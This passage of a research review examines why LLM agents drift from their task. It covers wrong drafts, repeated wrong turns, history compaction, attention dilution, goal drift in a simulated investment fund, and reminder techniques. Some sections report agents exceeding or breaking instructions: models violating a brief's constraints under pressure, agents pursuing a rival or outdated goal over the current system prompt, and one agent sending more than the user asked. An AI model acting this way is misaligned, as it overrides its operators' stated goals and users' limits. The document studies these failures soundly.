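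Filtering was less reliable on other problems. On CRUXEval, Qwen3-32B scored only 62.9% with filtering, compared with 75.8% with no draft, and rewriting did better than filtering for three of the six models. Both methods also at least double the computation needed to answer. A developer could use the extra computation for a second attempt with no draft, which is a tougher comparison than the single attempt in the table.

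### Training a model to begin again

Cheng and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over after finding an error. They built 80,000 training examples, half with correct drafts and half with wrong ones. For a wrong draft, the example joined a successful check of the draft to a solution the model had written without seeing any draft. For a correct draft, it joined a successful check to a statement that the model could reuse the answer.

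After training, accuracy with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on the AIME 2024 problems. On the other three contests, it rose by only 2 to 7 points and stayed far below accuracy without a draft. Reinforcement learning with GRPO, which rewarded only the final answer, raised accuracy by 2 to 5 points across the four contests.

Leaving out the instruction to check the draft worked better than the training on all four contests. Without the instruction, the untrained model scored 41.3% on AIME 2024 and 46.6% on AIME 2025, where the trained model scored 20.7%.

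The training also made the model worse at using correct drafts. When the prompt contained a correct draft, its accuracy fell from 73.1% to 50.6% on AIME 2024 and by 25 to 28 points on the other contests. Putting these figures into the formula for long-run accuracy gives a rise from 39% to 45% on AIME 2024 but a fall on each of the other three contests. An agent's history usually contains good steps as well as bad ones, so a model that discards too much of it may gain little.

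### The same wrong answer over several turns

An agent may also make the same mistake more than once before it tries something else. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pigeonholing* with invented conversations in which the user asks a question, the model appears to give a wrong answer, and the user repeats the question without comment. They call it "pigeonholing" when such a context confines a model to a narrow set of answers.

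On 43 problems about shapes, two wrong turns in the history lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 45.6% to 16.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 64.9% to 38.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell only from 84.6% to 79.3%. The headline loss of 38% to 40% is an average of relative losses, not percentage points, and it obscures the large difference between models.

Nam and colleagues then varied the number of wrong turns for three small models. The table gives average accuracy across six multiple-choice tests.

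| Wrong turns in the conversation | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 58.0% | 41.2% | 65.1% |
| 1 | 48.1% | 24.2% | 58.8% |
| 2 | 44.5% | 21.8% | 55.4% |
| 3 | 41.4% | 18.8% | 52.3% |
| 5 | 37.8% | 15.7% | 49.3% |

Accuracy fell most after the first wrong turn and kept falling with later ones. Each added turn also made the conversation longer, so we can't tell from these averages how much of the decline came from repeated mistakes and how much from length.

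The choice of wrong answer gives better evidence, because extra length might make a model less accurate but gives it no reason to prefer one particular wrong option. Nam and colleagues picked the planted answer at random from the wrong options. GPQA-Diamond has three wrong options per question, so a model that ignored the conversation would choose the planted one in about a third of its errors. Across seven models, the planted answer accounted for 45% to 87% of errors after two wrong turns and 75% to 99% after ten.

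Correct answers also narrowed the models' choices. When Nam and colleagues repeated a working program five times in the conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the same program in all 50 samples for three of five coding problems. Without the example, it wrote between 3 and 27 different programs for each of those problems. Even a sound earlier attempt can therefore make an agent less likely to look for another approach.

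Nam and colleagues also added planted errors to the training of the three small models. This raised accuracy by a relative average of 43% over ordinary reinforcement learning when the test conversation contained three wrong turns. The gains varied widely. Qwen3-4B rose from 47.3% to 65.2% on tests of social reasoning but did not improve on tests of logic and knowledge.

The training helped much less reliably when the models had to recover from their own mistakes. Over three successive attempts at GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-4B scored 54.0% with the new training and 53.0% with ordinary training, a difference of two questions. Gemma-2-2B improved from 26.8% to 34.9%. Nam and colleagues point out that ignoring a planted mistake requires only the ability the model already had, while recovering from its own mistake may require solving a problem it could not solve before.

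### Changing the errors but not the length

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison between the effects of the history's length and its content. The task needs almost no knowledge or planning. The model reads a list that gives each of 100 words a value from −99 to 99. It then receives one word per turn and replies with the running total. If the total is 20 and the next word is worth −64, the right reply is −44.

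Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so one early mistake did not make every later turn count as an error. Accuracy on individual turns still fell as the task went on.

To find the cause, they replaced the model's earlier replies with a history in which they controlled the share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Every version had the same number of earlier turns in the same format, so only the errors varied.

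The length of the history and the errors in it both reduced accuracy. Even with no errors in the history, the model was less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning, because the model's output depends on its own past mistakes.

The effects of history length and earlier errors also varied differently with model size. Very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose. A larger model or a longer context window may therefore solve the problem of length but not the problem of earlier errors.

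The results of Cheng and colleagues also suggest, though less clearly, that extra text is not the only cause of the harm. A wrong draft lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems by 34 points, while a correct draft raised it by 21. If extra text were the only cause, both drafts should have lowered accuracy. But a correct draft also supplies the answer, which could outweigh any harm from its length.

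*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the accuracy of three models fell from about 60% in the first five turns of a conversation to about 10% after turn 20. In conversations where the questions stayed easy, accuracy in the later turns was 82% to 86% when a verified summary replaced the full history. The summary was both shorter and more reliable than the full history, so this comparison cannot show whether length or reliability made the difference.

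### Does thinking protect a model from its mistakes?

Qwen3 models with thinking turned on did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that these models did not refer to their earlier answers in their reasoning. The harness had also removed the reasoning from previous turns, which may have reduced the influence of the history.

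This seems to conflict with the losses that Cheng and colleagues found in reasoning models, including Qwen3-32B. The difference probably comes from the tasks. In the addition task, a thinking model can work out the new total without relying on its old replies. A wrong draft of a contest solution is an attempt at the same problem the model has to solve, so its ideas are harder to set aside. Qwen3-32B scored only 43.8% on the AIME 2024 problems without the instruction to read the draft closely, against 41.3% with it, so that instruction is not the main reason for the losses.

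Asking models to check more did not reliably help in the addition task either. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify the previous total at every turn and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma 3 models that wrote out their reasoning improved at first, but the checks filled their context windows sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

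### Planted mistakes and real histories

A draft placed in a prompt only approximates an agent's history. The drafts that Cheng and colleagues used were finished solutions, often by another model, with the private reasoning removed. An agent's history also contains tool calls, search results and error messages. These can supply a fact missing from the first attempt, so a failed attempt may be more useful to an agent than to a model solving a contest problem. But the agent wrote the mistakes itself and may be inclined to repeat them.

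Sinha and colleagues looked for similar failures in real runs by reading other researchers' notes on failed agents. They estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a test for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online store), and 48% on ALFWorld. They judged the failures by hand, and acknowledge that whether a step is correct is often a matter of opinion. The notes also cannot show that an agent would have succeeded without the earlier mistake.

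A case in *CompAct-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models compact an agent's history, comes closer to showing how a doubtful idea carries over. An agent looking for a school had found Emmanuel College in Warrnambool, which matched two of the question's clues and contradicted two others. The agent did not accept it, and its search continued for another 31 actions.

Twelve models each summarized the history up to that point, and an agent continued from each summary. The runs from ten of these summaries mostly failed early, after 2 to 22 actions. The two fastest runs submitted an answer after only two actions, and their summaries had the heading "Answer Identified" or explained away the conflicting clues. Only two summaries kept other candidates open and led to the right answer, and one of those runs succeeded by finding a web page that reproduced the benchmark question.

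All twelve versions also included the assumption that the school was in a gold-rush town. The first agent had introduced this assumption during its search, and the original question did not mention it.

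## Does the agent really forget the original question?

People often describe an agent that drifts from its task as having forgotten the question. The word covers three different faults, and each has its own test:

- The question is no longer in the context. A developer can check this by searching the text that the model received for the user's words.
- The question is in the context but has little influence on the next step, because so much other text surrounds it. Swapping it for a different question late in the run would change little, even if harmless text of the same length replaced the agent's history.
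- The question is in the context but something in the history outweighs it, such as an earlier plan or a failed attempt. Swapping the question might again change little, but replacing the history with harmless text of the same length would restore the question's influence.

### When the text is gone

When a harness compacts a long history into a summary, the agent loses whatever the summary omits. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) measured this on ProgramBench, a coding benchmark whose tasks include three rules against cheating. The first summary dropped about one of the three rules on average, although the instructions for writing it required the user's constraints. Each later summary was based on the previous one, so a lost rule never came back.

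The same paper examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had stated 269 constraints before a compaction. About 81% of the constraints survived. Instructions about how to work or what to avoid disappeared about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can recover a description from the half-finished program, but the program rarely records how the user wanted it written.

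A harness can exempt the question from compaction. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a harness for an agent that operates computer programs. It keeps the task request, the latest view of the screen and the last few steps intact, and summarizes older history.

An agent can follow a summary of the task instead of the original request, even when the request is still in its context. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) reports 15 runs in which a summary changed the meaning of the task. In one, a user wanted to send a friend the movie titles that the friend had asked for. The summary reduced this to sending the movie list, and the agent sent every title in the user's note, although the original prompt was still in its context.

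### Repeating a rule and breaking it

A simple way to check whether a model has lost an instruction is to ask the model to restate it. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models 38 research briefs with firm constraints. Over six turns, a simulated user pressed for a more novel or more elaborate proposal. When Kruthof asked for the brief in a separate copy of the conversation, the models restated it with 97.3% accuracy.

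Models sometimes restated the original constraints correctly but still made proposals that stretched or broke at least one. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as the judge, found this in as few as 7.9% of runs for GPT-5.4 and as many as 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. It rated most of these as stretches. Human raters were stricter and found an outright violation in 36.6% of the proposals written under pressure, compared with 7.7% of those written in a single turn.

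The number of turns does not explain why the models departed from the brief. When the user only wrote "Continue" for six turns, the models followed the brief more closely, and the gap was no smaller after adjusting for the length of the final proposals. But a request to add another component is in tension with a brief that limits the project, so a model may relax a constraint because it is obeying the latest instruction.

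Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, found the same split in a smaller study of ordinary conversations. In 88.6% of failures, the model could still state the rule it had broken.

These results show that the text was present and readable, but not how much it influenced the answer, because asking the model for a rule directs its attention to that rule in a way the ordinary task does not.

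### The arithmetic of attention

A model contains many attention heads, units that each weigh the earlier text in their own way. A head gives every token *i* a score $s_i$ and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Take a 30-token question beside 10,000 tokens of history. If all the scores are equal, the question gets 30/10,030 of the attention, or 0.3%. If each question token scores higher than each history token by Δ, the question's share becomes

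$$\frac{30\,e^{\Delta}}{30\,e^{\Delta} + 10{,}000}$$

This is one half when $e^{\Delta} = 10{,}000/30$, which gives Δ = ln(333), or about 5.8. The table repeats the calculation for longer histories.

| Tokens of history | Question's share with equal scores | Question's share with an advantage of 5.8 | Advantage needed for half |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 0.3% | 50% | 5.8 |
| 100,000 | 0.03% | 9% | 8.1 |
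| 1,000,000 | 0.003% | 1% | 10.4 |

*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that the advantage in score the question requires grows with the logarithm of the history's length, so a history ten times as long requires an extra advantage of only 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. A model can therefore learn to offset dilution by scoring the question higher, although an advantage learned on short histories may be too small for long ones. Designers can also build in a correction. One method described in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the length.

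The content of the history also matters. Suppose the question has its advantage of 5.8, but 30 tokens of the history, perhaps from an old subtask, score just as high. The question's share of attention then falls from a half to a third, the same fall that another 10,000 ordinary tokens would cause. In *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, Hayase and Karakida (2026) prove a general result of this kind, that how much attention must be sharpened depends on how many competing tokens score close to the top.

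*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) tracked the share of attention that went to the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. The share stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, but dropped from one turn to the next. This differs from the equal-score case, in which the share would fall with every new token.

### Attention share is not influence

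A token that receives little attention can determine the output, because an attention head's effect depends on both the token's weight and what the head reads from it. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) therefore tested influence directly in *Goal Encoding in LLMs* by changing what a model read while it worked.

Researchers had Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct write a program from a list of two to four subtasks. Partway through, they made 250 of its attention heads read the task description from a different prompt, but left the code written so far in place. In about 94% of cases, the model then wrote code for the next subtask in the other prompt. This suggests that the model keeps rereading the task as it works, instead of reading it once and carrying the goal forward.

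The heads can also substitute for one another. In the upper layers, 122 selected heads were enough to keep the model on task when the researchers hid the task from all the others. Yet hiding it from only those 122 also did little harm, and performance fell sharply only when they hid it from 250. A drop in some heads' attention to the question may therefore not change what the model does. However, the prompts were short, so these experiments do not show whether the task still influences the model after a hundred tool calls.

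### Tracing lost information in 2024

An older study, *Focus on Your Question!* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024), found cases in which the question did lose influence. It examined commonsense questions that a model got right when it answered directly but wrong when it wrote out its reasoning first. Asked what kind of status the bald eagle is given, the model chose "protection" when answering directly. When it reasoned first, it described the eagle as a symbol of America and chose "america". In other cases, the reasoning stayed on the subject and only the final answer strayed.

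Li and colleagues studied two models with 13 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Baichuan 2. They estimated how much each attention link from the question contributed to the text in the reasoning stage by scaling the link up from zero in small steps and adding up its effect on the output. The question contributed less to reasoning that strayed than to correct reasoning, and the gap was widest around the 15th layer.

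For the answer stage, they added random noise to the model's internal activity at the question and measured the effect on its chosen answer:

$$\mathrm{DE} = \frac{P - P^{*}}{P}$$

Here *P* is the probability of that answer without the noise and *P\** is its probability with the noise. If the effect is close to zero, the answer hardly depended on the question at that point. Noise in the first attention layer had a large effect in correct cases and a much smaller one in cases where the answer strayed.

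This is direct evidence that a question can be present and have little influence, but poor evidence that length is to blame, because the reasoning was only a few sentences long. The weak link to the question may also be a result of the drift rather than its cause, since a sentence about America naturally draws less on a question about legal status. The researchers obtained correct reasoning for comparison by giving the model the right answer as a hint, which could have tied the text more closely to the question. They found a smaller gap when they gave hints on questions the model had already reasoned through correctly, so the hint is probably not the whole explanation.

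The proposed fix, RIDERS, favors words that attend more to the question while the model writes its reasoning. It then moves the question to after the reasoning, before the model answers. The table gives Llama 2's average results on five sets of questions. The last column shows the share of wrong answers that were to questions the model got right when it answered directly.

| Method | Accuracy | Errors on questions it could answer directly |
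|---|---:|---:|
| Direct answer | 59.8% | – |
| Written reasoning | 60.4% | 37.1% |
| Self-Refine, one round | 52.4% | 44.3% |
| Moving the question only | 63.7% | 23.4% |
| RIDERS | 65.3% | 13.5% |

Written reasoning barely changed the average accuracy, so it must have fixed about as many answers as it spoiled. RIDERS kept more of the fixes and spoiled fewer answers, which supports the diagnosis, although the researchers tuned it separately for each set. A round of self-correction made the results worse.

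In *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in newer reasoning models. When the models wrote a correct answer, their attention usually moved forward through the reasoning and returned to its key steps. It was usually more scattered when the answer was wrong. However, they measured attention to the reasoning, not to the question.

### Several problems in one context

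Most of *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) scrambles the wording of AIME problems, for example by reversing the letters of each word, but a separate test puts much more text between a question and its answer. It gives the model several unrelated problems in one prompt and scores only the last. The model's reasoning about the earlier problems then separates the last problem's wording from its solution, much as an agent's history separates the question from the next step.

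Accuracy on the last problem fell for all five open models, which had 7 to 120 billion parameters. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 lost less accuracy, although the researchers tested them only with one or four problems.

Golikov and colleagues then measured attention in some of the open models as they solved the fourth of four problems. In the middle and late layers, 10% to 16.5% of attention went to the earlier problems and their solutions. They call this dilution of attention and argue that it degrades the reasoning. But if the four solutions were about equally long, attention spread evenly over the text would have put roughly three-quarters or more on the earlier problems. The models had therefore offset most of the dilution, and the experiment does not test whether the remaining share did any harm. The measurement also combines the wording of the fourth problem with the solution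 in progress, so it does not show how much attention the question itself received.

The lower accuracy has other possible causes. An answer counted as wrong if the model ran out of tokens, which is more likely when it has several problems to solve. Models may also think less when the context contains other material. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that models wrote up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens for the same problems under such conditions, and that four models lost 9% to 15% of their accuracy on a set of olympiad problems.

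### Is length itself harmful?

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) makes the strongest case that input length itself hurts performance. Five models lost 13.9% to 85% of their performance on mathematics, question answering and coding as the input grew, even when they could retrieve all the relevant information. The loss persisted when the researchers replaced the irrelevant text with whitespace, and also when they masked the filler, which hides it from attention but leaves the question and the evidence as far apart as before.

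In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) disputes what masking shows. Liu hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asked for the code. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly at least 96% of the time with 32,000 tokens of visible random words, numbers or repeated sentences, but about 50% of the time when Liu masked the same filler. Masking leaves a long gap in the position numbers, and the model was not trained on such gaps, so the gap itself may have lowered accuracy.

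Competing statements did far more harm than neutral text. When the filler was other statements about secret codes, some giving the river a different code, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. At a fixed length of 2,048 tokens, one competing code for the river made the right one about four times less likely on average, and six or more made it about 30 times less likely. Statements about other objects' codes did much less harm.

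Across five small models, the attention left on the true statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss, while length explained 2% to 8%. Qwen2.5-1.5B's performance barely changed until the model had lost about half of that attention, then collapsed.

However, a model that reads two codes for the same river has no basis for choosing between them, so part of this loss is unavoidable and has little to do with forgetting. An agent, by contrast, can at least tell the user's message from its own notes. The results also come from only one retrieval task. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, 4,096 tokens of neutral text lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy only from 59.1% to 57.5%, but the same amount of whitespace lowered it to 36.0%. Some kinds of padding can therefore lower accuracy even without a competing statement, which is consistent with the running-total experiment, where smaller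 models lost accuracy even with an error-free history.

### An investment fund with two goals

The goal-drift experiments resemble an agent's situation more closely because they combine a stated goal, a long history and a rival goal. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) puts a model in charge of an imaginary investment fund. The system prompt sets a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each step represents a quarter of a year, in which the agent reads the latest prices and buys or sells stocks. Some stocks suit the goal and others suit a rival goal, such as profit, so each purchase shows which goal the agent is pursuing.

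In one version, the agent receives emails and news articles that contain arguments for the rival goal but no orders to adopt it. In a goal-switching version, the agent has instructions in its system prompt to pursue profit until the fund reaches a set size, then return to reducing emissions and sell the high-emission stocks.

The drift score for actions compares the test with an undisturbed run. If the agent puts 80% of its available budget into suitable stocks in the undisturbed run and 60% in the test, the score is 0.2. A separate score for inaction measures how many unsuitable stocks the agent fails to sell.

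When the prompt only stated the goal, the emails and articles caused all four models to drift. Scores were 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Also telling the agent to ignore the other aim removed most of the drift. Perhaps some of these agents still remembered the goal but read its loose wording as leaving room for other concerns.

Goal switching caused more drift, even with the stronger prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an action score of zero in all 240 runs, including some with more than 90,000 tokens of profit-seeking in the history. However, it sometimes failed to sell a few old stocks.

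Arike and colleagues then separated the effect of length from that of content. They replaced the profit phase with one message that repeated a single token until it was as long as the original phase, and drift was far lower in almost every case. Next, they restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies, tool calls and results with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these examples.

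The paper concludes that the agents were mainly matching patterns in their own past behavior, but calls the evidence from the random strings only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. This test shows imitation rather than the adoption of a new goal, since an agent that imitates random strings makes no trades, and that counts as drift. The repeated-token comparison is more informative because it shows that distance from the system prompt was not enough to cause most of the drift.

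### Taking over another agent's drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and a profit goal. The newer models showed almost no drift under 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then had each model take over after step 30 of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and continue for ten more steps.

A third test reversed the goal. A model pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make emissions the goal and continued for ten more steps. This is close to the test of swapping the question late in a run.

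| Model | Own history, under pressure | After taking over GPT-4o mini's run | After the goal in the system prompt changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Almost no drift | Returned to the goal | Followed the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Almost no drift | Drifted further | Followed the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Almost no drift | Usually identified the goal, returned only in part | Followed the new goal |
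| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no drift | Some drift | Kept to the old goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Almost no drift | Usually identified the goal, returned only in part | Usually followed the new goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Almost no drift | Drifted further | Kept to the old goal |

The first two tests use the same goal and 30-step histories, so the number of steps cannot explain why a model drifted in one and not the other. The difference was the record of bad trades, whose influence resembles contextual drag from a wrong draft. The goal reversal shows the same influence from a model's own history. For Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking, 15 steps of earlier behavior outweighed the current system prompt. However, the pressure messages now argued for profit, which may have added to the effect.

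Several models that failed to recover had not forgotten the goal in the ordinary sense. After taking over a longer goal-switching run, most put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten steps. Unclear prompts sometimes caused the failure. GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only when the prompt stated that the whole budget, including stocks already held, had to serve the goal.

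The effect also depends on the task. In a second simulation by Menon and colleagues, the agent ranks emergency room patients and is assigned the goal of putting insured patients first. When models took over a run that had already drifted from this goal, most returned to it, with Qwen3-235B the main exception. The pressure test in the investment fund also relied on a single GPT-4o mini run, so a different run might have produced more or less drift.

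### Which kind of forgetting is it?

Agents do literally forget, but only when a harness removes or rewrites text, and the documented losses mostly concern side constraints. When the question is still in the context, the best-supported explanation for drift is that other content has more influence on the agent. Drift mostly disappeared when filler replaced the agent's earlier behavior, and returned when a model that otherwise stayed on task was given a history of drifting. There is weaker evidence that length alone dilutes the question's influence. Models can offset much of this dilution, and neutral text did little harm in retrieval, but its effect on long reasoning is still unknown.

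None of these experiments tracked the original question's influence over a long run as an agent accumulated its own failed calls and critiques. The researchers gave the investment agents a competing goal, whereas an agent in a correction loop produces the competing text itself.

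## Does restating the question or the goal at each step help?

Restating the question is the easiest remedy to apply when an agent drifts away from it. The harness copies the user's words to the end of the context, close to the tool results and critiques that may outweigh them. Each copy of a short question adds a few dozen tokens, and the method requires no training. However, experiments with agents provide little evidence that restating the question helps on its own. There is better evidence for telling the agent how far the task has progressed, as long as the report is accurate.

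### Two changes tested as one

In 2024, Li and colleagues compared Focused ReAct with ordinary ReAct on 150 HotpotQA questions. Focused ReAct restates the question at every step and forces an answer when an action repeats.

| Model | ReAct | Focused ReAct | Additional right answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.0% | 12.6% | 16 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 22.0% | 26.0% | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0% | 23.3% | 14 |

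The headline gain of 530% is Gemma's rise from 3 right answers to 19. Phi's gain of six answers could be chance.

Li and colleagues never tested restating the question or forcing an answer alone, but some evidence suggests that the forced answer accounted for much of the improvement. Gemma's average time per question fell from 11.7 to 7.7 seconds. Restating the question could shorten a run only by helping the agent find the answer sooner, while a forced answer shortens any run that would otherwise have continued. In their corrected version of the run about the architect Howard Van Doren Shaw, the agent searches once, the harness prompts it for an answer, and it submits Marktown. The original agent had also found that name but never submitted it, so it may have needed a prompt to answer more than a reminder of the question.

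### "Are you sure?"

A request to check an answer can distract a model from the question. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, gave models 3,270 yes-or-no questions and followed each answer with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." Over ten rounds of this, GPT-3.5-turbo changed its answer more than six times on 81.3% of the questions. In Llama-3-8B, the request affected the model's internal preference for each answer much as the statement "You are wrong" did.

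Zhang and colleagues removed one part of the prompt at a time and measured its influence by the change in the log-probability of the final answer. When a model abandoned a right answer, the request to check usually had the most influence. When it kept a right answer, the original question had more influence, and the model's own first answer was never the most influential part. These conversations were short, so a long history cannot explain why the question lost influence.

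The simplest fix was to repeat the question after the request to check. Zhang and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the models on ten examples (four for Llama) in which the model kept a correct answer when asked to check it. The table gives the EIR in brackets, which is the share of correct first answers that became wrong after the check.

| Model | First answer | After a check | Check with question repeated | Check after fine-tuning |
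|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 79.2% (11.3%) | 83.6% (6.0%) | 87.7% (0%) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 74.6% | 62.5% (34.0%) | 67.4% (23.1%) | 76.2% (0%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 49.2% (58.8%) | 52.4% (52.8%) | 70.3% (0%) |

Repeating the question reduced the damage in all three models, but each would still have done better without the check. Under the two-rate model, GPT-4o's figures imply that a check corrected about 29% of wrong answers whether or not the question was repeated, so repetition helped by reducing how often the check made right answers wrong. The ratio of ECR to EIR rose from about 2.6 to 4.8, close to the 5.3 it has to exceed for a check to improve on 84.1% accuracy.

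Fine-tuning stopped the models from changing right answers to wrong ones, but partly by making them keep their first answer whether or not it was right. Before fine-tuning, Llama corrected about two-thirds of its wrong answers, which is easy on yes-or-no questions for a model that often changes its answer. Afterwards it corrected about 2%, while GPT-4o still corrected about a quarter.

Zhang and colleagues tested the repeated question only on yes-or-no questions. They tried the fine-tuned models on harder tasks, with uneven results. In programming, GPT-4o's accuracy after a check rose from 72.6% to 82.6% with fine-tuning. In ALFWorld, a check lowered its success rate from 35.1% to 14.2% before fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned version reached only 14.9%. Some of the ALFWorld failures had little to do with the question. In one, the model no longer produced the exact syntax of a command after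 a refinement prompt of more than 2,000 tokens.

### Reading a question twice

Repeating a question also helps in single prompts, but for a different reason. A language model processes text from left to right, so it can't use the end of a question when it processes the beginning. If the question appears twice, the model can use the whole first copy when it processes each word of the second.

In *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023) added the line "Read the question again" and a second copy of the question to the prompt. When the models wrote out their reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 59.0% to 61.6% for OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and from 78.8% to 80.6% for ChatGPT. Accuracy peaked at two or three readings and then declined. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model may treat many copies as examples to follow and start repeating the question.

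In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) repeated the entire prompt. When models answered without written reasoning, this significantly improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and worsened none. Padding the prompt with periods to the same length did not help, so the gain came from the repeated content. When the models reasoned step by step, results improved in 5 combinations, worsened in 1 and tied in 22. Leviathan and colleagues had expected a smaller benefit there because models often begin their reasoning by restating the request. They left multi-turn conversations to future work.

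An agent usually has what a second copy of the question provides, because the complete question is already in its context when it writes its next step, and it usually reasons before acting. The single-prompt results therefore don't show that restating the question after 50 tool calls would restore its influence. The decline after three readings is also a reason for caution about a harness that adds a copy at every step and keeps them all.

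### Comparing the current state with the goal

*ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) asks the agent to do more than repeat the goal. It replaces ReAct's thought about the next action with a reflection on the agent's current state in relation to the goal. In a task to put a spray bottle on a toilet, a ReAct thought might be that the agent has found the bottle and needs to take it. The corresponding reflection is that the agent is at cabinet 2 and has found the bottle, which brings it closer to placing it on the toilet.

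The text just before an action strongly affects which action the model chooses. Kim and colleagues measured the entropy of Llama-3.1-8B's choices in ALFWorld, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over many actions. Entropy averaged 1.23 when the model acted without a thought and 0.30 when it wrote one first. Writing a thought therefore concentrates probability on fewer actions, which helps when the thought is good but can favor a bad action when the thought is mistaken.

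The table gives success rates on ALFWorld and on ScienceWorld, a text game of school science tasks.

| Model | ALFWorld: ReAct | ALFWorld: ReflAct | ScienceWorld: ReAct | ScienceWorld: ReflAct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 93.3% | 55.9% | 57.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.0% | 66.4% | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 81.3% | 83.6% | 53.1% | 58.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1% | 60.5% | 27.5% | 33.2% |

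The gains were uneven, and the smallest model's gain on ALFWorld was by far the largest. Kim and colleagues used that model to test whether stating the goal was enough.

| What Llama-3.1-8B wrote before each action | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plan for the next action (ReAct) | 29.1% | 27.5% |
| Current state | 28.4% | 13.3% |
| Goal | 20.9% | 18.5% |
| State and goal | 29.9% | 24.6% |
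| State, goal and plan | 39.6% | 25.6% |
| State in relation to the goal (ReflAct) | 60.5% | 33.2% |

Stating the goal alone, which is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing plain restatement in an agent, did worse than ReAct on both games. But the model wrote the goal instead of a plan, so the lower scores may come from the missing plan. The version with the state, the goal and a plan is a fairer test. It scored 10.5 points higher than ReAct on ALFWorld and 1.9 points lower on ScienceWorld. ReflAct did much better than this version on both games, which suggests that the benefit comes from working out what remains to be done.

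In one run, a ReflAct agent tried to cool a lettuce with a fridge while standing at a countertop, and the game returned a message that nothing happened. In its next reflection, the agent recognized that it had to be at the fridge, so it went there. The ReAct agent in the clean-knife task, by contrast, restated its subgoal without comparing it with the state of the knife.

The new instruction may not explain the whole gain, because Kim and colleagues also gave the agent a worked example in which GPT-4o-mini had rewritten the thoughts as reflections. There is evidence that ReAct agents in ALFWorld depend heavily on their examples. Kim and colleagues tested only text games, and say the method may need changes for mathematics and programming.

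### Repeating the rules or reporting the state

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) tested both kinds of reminder in a 400-step bookkeeping task. At each step, Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, read a record with a code and two numbers. It had to reply with a count of the records so far, the code and the sum of the numbers, or report a duplicate if the code had appeared before.

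Without reminders, the model never got the count wrong in 8,000 steps and rarely made errors recognizing duplicates. When the harness repeated the full rules before every record, the model made a duplicate error within the first 25 steps in all eight runs. A list of the codes already seen reduced duplicate errors but caused counting errors in all 20 runs. A block of irrelevant text did the same. A reminder can therefore help with one part of a task and disrupt another.

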